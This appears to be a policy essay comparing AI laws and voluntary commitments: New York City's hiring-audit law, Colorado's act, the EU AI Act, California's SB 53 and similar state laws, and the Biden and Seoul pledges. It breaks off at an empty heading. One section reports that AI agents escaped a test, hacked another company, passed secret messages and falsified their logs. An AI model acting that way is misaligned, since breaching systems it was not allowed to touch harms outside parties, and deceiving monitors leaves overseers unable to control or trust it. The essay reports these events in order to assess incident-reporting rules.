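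The department had also examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, none of them proved, in the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data, and how the companies had published the results. Some defects are easy to spot. The law requires employers to publish the date on which they began using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date for 86% of the audits they collected. The department had written a workbook for such reviews but didn't use it, and it seldom asked the city's technology office for help, although it had an arrangement to do so.

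The department took its 32 names from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers that had posted audits, so it looked for violations only among companies that had visibly tried to comply. Its review could not have included an employer that used the software but published no audit.

Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement but the city rarely attempted it. The Comptroller's reading seems better, since the department had reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for a complaint.

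The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it refused to research why so few people complain, to set up a way of finding violators that doesn't depend on complaints, or to commit to fully investigating the potential breaches the Comptroller had found. If the city does not look for employers that post nothing, it has little basis for saying there are few of them.

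### Fines and effects

The fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. For a single continuous violation, the maximum is $547,500 a year, though the law does not say whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job posting, so a court might allow much more. The city's record gives a very rough idea of how likely a violator is to face a fine. If all 17 potential breaches were real, and the city's one finding was among them, the city caught about 6%. At that rate, an employer that faced the full $547,500 would expect to lose about $32,000 a year. (Some of the 17 may have been innocent, which would raise the rate, and employers that posted nothing were not in the sample, which would probably lower it.)

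Complying with Local Law 144 can cost an employer more than the auditor's fee. If the audit finds bias, publishing it may invite a discrimination suit that costs far more than the fine for not publishing. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may reasonably advise some clients to break the law for this reason. An employer that discloses a biased tool is thus more likely to be punished than one that hides it. A legislature could reduce the problem by giving some legal protection to employers that publish bad results and fix their tools, or by requiring employers to send every audit to the regulator.

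It is impossible to tell from the published audits whether the law made hiring fairer, because nobody knows how many tools are in use or what the unpublished results look like. There is a little evidence that it changed what employers did. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using the software for jobs in New York to comply with the law, but continued using it elsewhere. This helps applicants only if the human recruiters who took over are less biased than the software. The law also produced a small auditing industry and dozens of public reports.

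The department has changed since the Comptroller's audit. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, along with a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help build cases. The department's $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash in September 2026, over alleged violations of the city's delivery worker laws, shows that it can bring a large case when it chooses to. In the autumn it also joined two other city agencies in a policy statement on AI, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026).

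The agency's bigger budget and staff suggest that it is learning to enforce its laws, but a penalty for a hiring tool would be stronger evidence. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote, the Comptroller found that action had been rare up to mid-2025, and WilmerHale's leading examples from 2026 concern delivery workers' pay. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how hiring tools affect employees. The city would have learned more by planning that study in 2021, when researchers could still have recorded how employers hired before the hiring-tool law took effect.

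### Colorado replaces its act

New York let employers decide what to do about a biased tool, while Colorado tried to require them to prevent the bias. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI Act in May 2024. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. Both the developers of these systems and the organisations using them had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Organisations using them also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general. People affected had a right to know that a system was involved, to be told the reasons for an adverse decision, to correct wrong data and, where feasible, to appeal to a person. Only the attorney general could enforce the act,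 with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

As written, this law was much stronger than New York's. It required firms to act on what they found, and the attorney general could demand the impact assessments without waiting for a complaint. But Polis had signed it with published reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on how, and in a special session in August 2025 they postponed the effective date to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, before the act had taken effect, a new law replaced it.

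The new law dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the annual impact assessments. It relies on notice, so people must still be told that an automated system is involved. If a decision goes against them, they can seek an explanation, a correction and human review.

Technology companies, investors and business groups had pressed for the change, and Polis supported them. President Trump added federal pressure in December 2025, when he criticised Colorado's act by name in an executive order against state AI laws. Supporters of the change argued that nobody could say in advance how much testing "reasonable care" required, and that small firms that only buy software would bear much of the cost. They also pointed out that civil-rights law already forbids discrimination, whether a person or a machine is responsible.

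Their best argument is that someone who has been refused a loan gains more from an explanation and a human reviewer than from an impact assessment in a company's files. New York's experience partly supports this, because hardly any applicant could find or use the audits there. A notice sent directly to someone after a decision that matters to them is likely to work better than one in the footer of a careers page.

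Yet a rejected applicant can't see the kind of discrimination that an impact ratio measures, because it shows up only when someone compares the results of many applicants. Making that comparison was one purpose of the annual assessment. A woman might be told, accurately, that she was rejected because of gaps in her employment history, and never learn that the software rejects women at twice the rate of men for that reason. Civil-rights law would still protect her in principle, but she would have no evidence to support a claim. The replacement therefore made discrimination harder to detect, in addition to weakening legal duties.

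Other states have moved towards requiring notice, but not all have given up as much. The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law, due to take effect in October 2027, that borrows from New York's but requires disclosure instead of bias audits. Under the Connecticut law, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, but evidence of anti-bias testing can be considered, which gives employers some reason to test. Employers in Illinois have had to give notice since January 2026, and they commit a civil-rights violation if their use of AI has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. Legislatures can therefore spare firms paperwork and still hold them responsible for discrimination.

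Colorado's original act was never tested, so it would be unfair to count it as a rule that firms ignored. The campaign against it suggests that companies expected it to burden them, although they may have feared the paperwork more than the duty to prevent discrimination. For two years, however, people could point to Colorado as the state that had passed a broad AI law, even though nobody had to comply with its main provisions.

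### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices, such as inferring workers' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit and education. The rules that matter most for frontier developers are a separate set for general-purpose models, which can write, code and answer questions.

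Since August 2025, any company that releases a new general-purpose model in Europe has had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in several American laws. Developers of such models must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents.

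These duties are broad enough that two developers could read "assess and reduce" very differently. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that fills in much of the detail. A company that signs its safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, decide beforehand what level of risk it will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a simpler way to show that it is obeying the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds it.

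Much of this was familiar to the leading developers, since several already tested for dangerous capabilities and published frameworks. The code also includes some practices that not all of them followed, such as reporting to a public authority on a fixed timetable. It makes existing practices harder to abandon too, because a company can't opt out of the Act and keep selling in Europe.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, more than a thousand times what New York can charge for one continuous violation over a year. The maximum fine for using a banned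 practice is higher still, at 7% of turnover or €35 million.

A fine of that size would easily pass the penalty test if companies thought the Commission was likely to impose it. It is too soon to know whether it will, because large European investigations usually take years and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also demand documents or evaluate a model without announcing it, so outsiders may not see its first steps.

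The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 but have been delayed. Companies that followed technical standards written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC would be legally presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards were late. Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the national authorities that would enforce the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay that November, arguing that firms could not fairly be held to the rules before the standards existed. The rules now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

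The Commission's argument is reasonable but incomplete. Without a standard, a small manufacturer has to guess what the law requires, and a wrong guess may be expensive. But the legislature chose to make the law depend on standards bodies, so one missed deadline became the reason for moving another. This arrangement would not prevent the same thing from happening again in 2027.

The legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung warned about this design in a 2024 paper subtitled *Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?*, before any of the duties applied. They argue that the Act promises to protect fundamental rights but relies on methods from product-safety law. The developers of most high-risk systems certify their own compliance. The standards bodies are used to technical questions, such as how much weight a lift can carry, and have little experience of deciding how much discrimination is acceptable.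 Smuha and Yeung also object to the Act's broad exceptions and weak oversight. They fear that the Act will make people feel protected without protecting them much, which is close to calling it a symbolic law. Their worry about self-certification recalls Lauren Edelman's work on employers and civil-rights law.

Some evidence suggests that the Act did change what companies do, but most of it concerns documents. Companies that signed the code accepted duties to report to a regulator that could not yet fine anyone. xAI published a fuller version of its safety framework in August 2025, a few weeks after it signed the safety chapter. But it had also promised such a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024, so the Act may not be the reason. The effect on products is harder to judge. Meta's licences for its multimodal Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models withheld rights from people and companies based in the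 European Union, and Meta had complained about the region's unpredictable regulation. But its main complaint at the time was about data-protection law, and refusing to license a model in Europe doesn't make the model safer.

The critique and this evidence largely concern different parts of the Act. Smuha and Yeung object most sharply to the high-risk rules, which few companies have had to follow yet. The changes in conduct come from a handful of developers under the rules for general-purpose models, where the Commission has direct powers and only a few firms to watch. The Act could work tolerably well for frontier models and badly for the thousands of ordinary systems used to decide who gets a job or a loan.

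From December 2027, the Act's effect on hiring software can be compared fairly directly with that of New York's law. The Act places the main duties on the software's developer, which New York's law does not regulate. The developer must check its data for bias and take steps to reduce any it finds. It can avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that its system does only a minor preparatory task, but this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as most software that scores applicants does. An employer in Paris will therefore find it harder than one in Manhattan to avoid the law by saying that recruiters don't give the score much weight.

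## What do the American laws on the most powerful AI models require, and who can enforce them?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but Congress has not. Like New York City's hiring law, the three state laws rely mainly on disclosure. They go further by requiring a developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. Only California's law, SB 53, took effect in 2026, so almost all the evidence about how these laws work comes from California.

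### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The later laws have no equivalent of this last duty, under which a court could have held a developer responsible even if it had followed its own plan exactly.

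Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", which comes close to calling the bill symbolic. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same computing threshold and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could therefore train an enormous model without being subject to most of the law.

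We know in some detail what legislators cut from SB 53, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes in its analysis of the bill and gave the reason, which was to address the opposition's concerns. Among other things, legislators

- dropped outside audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
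- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust, by regulation, which developers the law covers;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- made developers' risk assessments of models they use internally confidential;
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

One would expect these changes if lobbying had diluted the bill, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to the technology industry. But Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, and Wiener told KQED that he had worked to produce one the governor would sign. Quite possibly, nothing much stronger could have become law in California that year.

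The cut to whistleblower protection is easy to underrate, because SB 53 protects an employee who reports a catastrophic danger to the attorney general only if her job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers and happens to see a model escaping from a test doesn't qualify, and neither does a contractor who runs safety tests. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer if she reports a breach of the law, though it may not protect her if what she saw was dangerous but legal. The headline of Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, goes a bit too far. Safety staff are the employees most likely to see worrying test results, and they do gain something, including an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on what the company has done.

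### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill than California's in June 2025. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed, barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees this alignment as a welcome alternative to a patchwork of conflicting state rules. New York still kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

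Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the law includes outside audits, which were dropped from both earlier laws.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Mainly developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue | Mainly developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue |
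| **Main duties** | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a framework, report on each new model, send the state summaries of internal-use risks | Publish and follow a framework, report on each new model, file with the new office | As in SB 53, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
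| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| **Start date** | None | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The Illinois deadlines and fines come from EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*. These laws cover any developer whose models people in the three states can use, so they reach well beyond those states. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The computing threshold will therefore cover more models each year without amendment. Adjusting it for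 more efficient training methods is harder, because California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year but only the legislature can adopt them.

### How the law enforces a company's own promises

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it manages risks from models that its own staff use before release. The law does not prescribe a particular safety test or set an acceptable level of risk. When the developer releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

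Before 2026, a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run risked little more than bad publicity. Now the attorney general can seek a penalty for skipping the test, and another if the developer falsely claimed to have run it. The second penalty doesn't apply if the developer made the claim in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that members of the public can't sue over a breach, but whistleblowers can sue over retaliation.

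One objection is that the law makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that scores above 60% on a test of dangerous biology until two outside teams have tried and failed to break its safeguards, while another promises to "apply appropriate mitigations". Both train a model that scores 70% and release it after one outside team has examined it. They have done the same thing, but only the first has clearly broken the law, so a lawyer would advise it to make its promises vaguer.

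John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. The second argument is strongest for companies that had already promised something specific. They can still weaken a promise, but they have to publish the new version and justify it. That publicity may not deter them much. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 permits such changes as long as the company follows the publication rules.

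The other reply is that legislators can learn from disclosures what to require later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an evidence dilemma in which making rules too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence in the meantime. (Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California agency that receives the incident reports.) I think this is the better argument, because even vague frameworks are useful for comparison.

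 If one company can name a test score that would stop a release, a later law can require the others to name one too.

The evidence has gaps, though. Companies send their summaries of internal-use risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in confidence, and California's public records law doesn't apply to them. The statutory wording on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page requires a summary of "any assessment" of those risks, so a company can report less by assessing less. Its framework has to describe how it assesses internal use, which limits this problem, but the company writes the framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's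 suspicions.

### What the fines amount to

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. A technology group with $400 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 80 seconds.

A fine of 3% of turnover, the percentage in the European Union's AI Act, would be $15 million for the first of these companies, $600 million for the second and $12 billion for the third. That is 15 times California's maximum for the company at the threshold and 12,000 times the maximum for the largest.

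Suppose a developer's framework calls for another month of testing, and the delay would cost $50 million in lost sales. Even if the attorney general were certain to find out, a company that skipped the tests and paid one $1 million penalty would still be $49 million better off. California would have to prove 50 separate violations to cancel the gain. New York or Illinois would have to prove 18, because the penalty is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (1 + 17 × 3 = 52). No court has yet decided how to count violations under these laws.

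SB 1047 would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing used to train a model. If that computing cost $1 billion, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of $100 million, and a later one $300 million.

These sums leave out the business a company could lose if a violation became public, which might cost it far more than the fine. A $1 million penalty is probably enough to make companies publish a framework, because publishing one is cheap, but it is much too small to make them delay a valuable release. Smaller developers don't face this penalty, because it applies only to those above the revenue threshold. A start-up that trains a frontier model has to report incidents, but the act sets no fine for hiding one.

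### The first year of SB 53

In December 2025 Anthropic released a framework written for SB 53, and in May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. There seems to be no official count of the companies that have published frameworks. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

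There is no public figure for incident reports either. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2027. A summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret, because companies are the first to decide whether something qualifies.

The first public accusation came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and that its framework required special safeguards against such models deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were needed only when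 a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, an ability it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

OpenAI's reading may well be what it had always intended. The dispute still shows the problem with letting a company write its own rule, because OpenAI used the rule's ambiguity in its defence. The law also did some good, because the Midas Project would have had nothing specific to check without a published framework, and its complaint would have had no legal basis without SB 53. There is no public record of the attorney general ruling on the complaint.

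In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition of an incident that all three state laws share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

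KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena say more cautiously that OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, and that there is no sign it meant to elicit an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, more than two weeks after Snow's testimony, outside investigators reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the deception requirement much easier to meet.

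The remaining obstacle is catastrophic risk. SB 53's list of ways a catastrophe could happen includes an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. But the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that it showed no materially greater chance of mass death or a billion-dollar loss. The agency's conclusion is defensible, though less obvious than Snow made it sound.

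Arnold and Llerena's strongest criticism is that officials need a report to learn whether an incident was deceptive or showed a greater risk, yet companies have to report only incidents that meet those conditions. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That defence would be more convincing if the law required companies to report when a risk had been demonstrated. According to Mission Local, other unauthorised intrusions by AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that came to light over the summer did not trigger the law either.

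Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right, since its definition of an incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. But it too required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack qualified.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. He could ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework for managing internal models, a question that doesn't depend on the definition of an incident. His office is also building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The xAI case in that article concerns sexualised images, which SB 53 doesn't cover. There seems to be no public record of a lawsuit or penalty under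 SB 53.

The attack changed OpenAI's position. The company had opposed SB 1047, but in August it called for amendments to SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers should have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security. Such a rule would cover the stage at which the July attack happened. It would also require developers to do something specific, which SB 53 mostly does not do.

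### Will Washington override the states?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order can't repeal SB 53, because overriding a state law with federal law (pre-emption) generally takes an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. Wiener told an audience in February that it was "absurd" for the administration to do nothing about AI federally and tell the states to do nothing too, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports.

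SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting rule that companies may follow instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. KPMG (2026) considers it unclear whether such provisions would protect the state laws from a challenge.

Congress could make a federal law a floor, which would let states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which would not. If the law required companies to report incidents within 15 days, Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor, but under a ceiling companies would have 15 days everywhere, including Illinois.

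The draft Great American AI Act leans towards setting a ceiling on state rules. According to LawAI, a legal research institute that criticises the breadth of the draft's pre-emption of state law, it would impose disclosure and incident-reporting duties much like California's. It would also authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and have the centre oversee independent auditors. The federal law could therefore be stronger than California's on audits, provided Congress appropriated the money. Pre-emption divides Republicans from each other as well as from Democrats. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the conservative Representative Chip Roy calls it a "non-starter".

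The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan has been rewriting since the election, would instead set a federal minimum that states could exceed. Illinois could then keep its audits and New York its oversight office, although the text may change again before a vote.

A few bills would go beyond disclosure and let the federal government keep a model off the market. The Sanders and Casar bill would bar the release of superintelligent systems. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Companies that refused would be barred from releasing their models, and those that released them anyway would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The bill wouldn't automatically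 block a model that did badly in the tests.

A ban on unapproved releases is easier to enforce than a duty to follow an internal policy, because anyone can see that a company has released a model. But it does much less to control models still inside the company. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack had not been released, so a power to block its release would not have stopped the attack.

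## Do companies keep the safety promises they make to governments?

While Congress has debated bills like these, the White House has mostly relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. The Biden administration collected one set in 2023, and the Trump administration collected another in September 2026. Sixteen companies also made promises at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. A company that breaks any of these promises pays no fine, so the only deterrent is what it would lose if the breach were exposed. Outsiders can only catch a breach if they know what the company promised and can see what it did, so clear wording and monitoring matter even more for a promise than for a statute.

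### Eight promises to the Biden White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the first set in July 2023. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to

- attack their own models to find dangerous flaws, which is called red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect their model weights from theft;
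- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark audio and images made by AI;
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do;
- research risks to society;
- apply AI to problems such as detecting cancer.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these promises down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. The promise to reward outsiders, for example, became two indicators: whether the company ran bounties or contests for finding flaws, and whether its existing bug-bounty programme covered AI. The researchers then searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers made each of the 480 judgements separately and agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team then settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments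 use terms that are hard to define, such as "protecting children" and "advancing privacy".

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

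The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper's detailed table gives Palantir full marks instead of zero, which would mean ten companies scored zero and the average was 23%.) Some of the companies that scored zero largely don't develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect. Their zeros are a bit inconsistent with the scoring for watermarking, where a company with nothing to watermark got full marks.

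All 16 companies published something about their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models. According to the table, only five reported the safety evaluations they had run.

### What the scores can and can't tell us

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence. But the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could have excellent security for its model weights and still score zero because it hadn't published the details. It might have a good reason not to, since a detailed account of its defences could help someone steal the weights.

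The scores can also be too generous. The researchers used only what companies disclosed, and they gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. OpenAI's score of 83% therefore means that it published adequate evidence for 83% of the indicators, not that it kept 83% of its promises.

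The scores also don't show that the promises changed anything. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the leading developers, and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Companies that signed in July 2023 also did better than those that signed in September, although both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for what the July signers already did in their ordinary business. If so, many of the best scores reflect things the companies would have done anyway, and the commitments did poorly on the duty test.

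The White House made the commitments harder to judge by never setting up a way to monitor them or report progress to the public, so companies assessed themselves. Salesforce, for example, credited itself with rewarding outsiders who found flaws, but did not specify that its programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that matched each promise to what it had done. Wang and colleagues recommend that every signatory publish a similar page after six months, and say what it changed because of the promise.

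Without a monitor, it is also unclear how long such promises last. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues, and the Trump administration did not cancel them when it rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. But when a reporter asked all 16 signatories in November 2024 whether they would keep the promises under the new president, only some said they would. Inflection said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Declining to comment doesn't break a promise, but it does suggest that companies can find it awkward to reaffirm a promise after the administration changes.

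### One document by one date

The main promise in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments was much easier to check. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In the framework, the company had to set out the level at which a risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

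Ten of the 16 original signatories met the deadline, if a draft counts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they didn't have to do anything new to keep the promise to publish. Naver, a South Korean company, followed in the summer of 2024. The other six, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, xAI and Abu Dhabi-based G42, published in February 2025, in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened. Six companies are unlikely to have chosen the same few days by chance, so the deadline almost certainly affected when they published, and it may be the reason some of them published at all.

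xAI's document was only a draft. It covered future models that the company was not yet developing, and xAI said it would revise it within three months. It took about six.

The remaining signatories were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of companies with frontier safety policies. By late 2025 it included 12 companies, among them two later signatories, Magic and Nvidia, but none of these six. Some of the six have general policies on responsible AI, and a company far from the frontier may have little to say about catastrophic risks, but all six had promised to publish a framework.

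SB 53 has since made the promise to publish a legal requirement for the largest developers. Mistral has also agreed to write a framework under the European code of practice, though it may not have to publish all of it.

The promise to hold back a dangerous model has fared less well, as the Future of Life Institute's finding about weakened pause promises suggests. Those changes may not break the Seoul commitments, because each company chooses its own thresholds and can rewrite them. The companies have nonetheless kept the cheap part of the bargain, publishing a document, more reliably than the expensive part. (How good those documents are is a separate question.)

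The companies also promised in Seoul to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but set no deadline. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published its safety report some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its promise, and Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right. If the text had required a safety report on the day of release, there would have been no dispute about whether Google had complied.

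### The White House accord of September 2026

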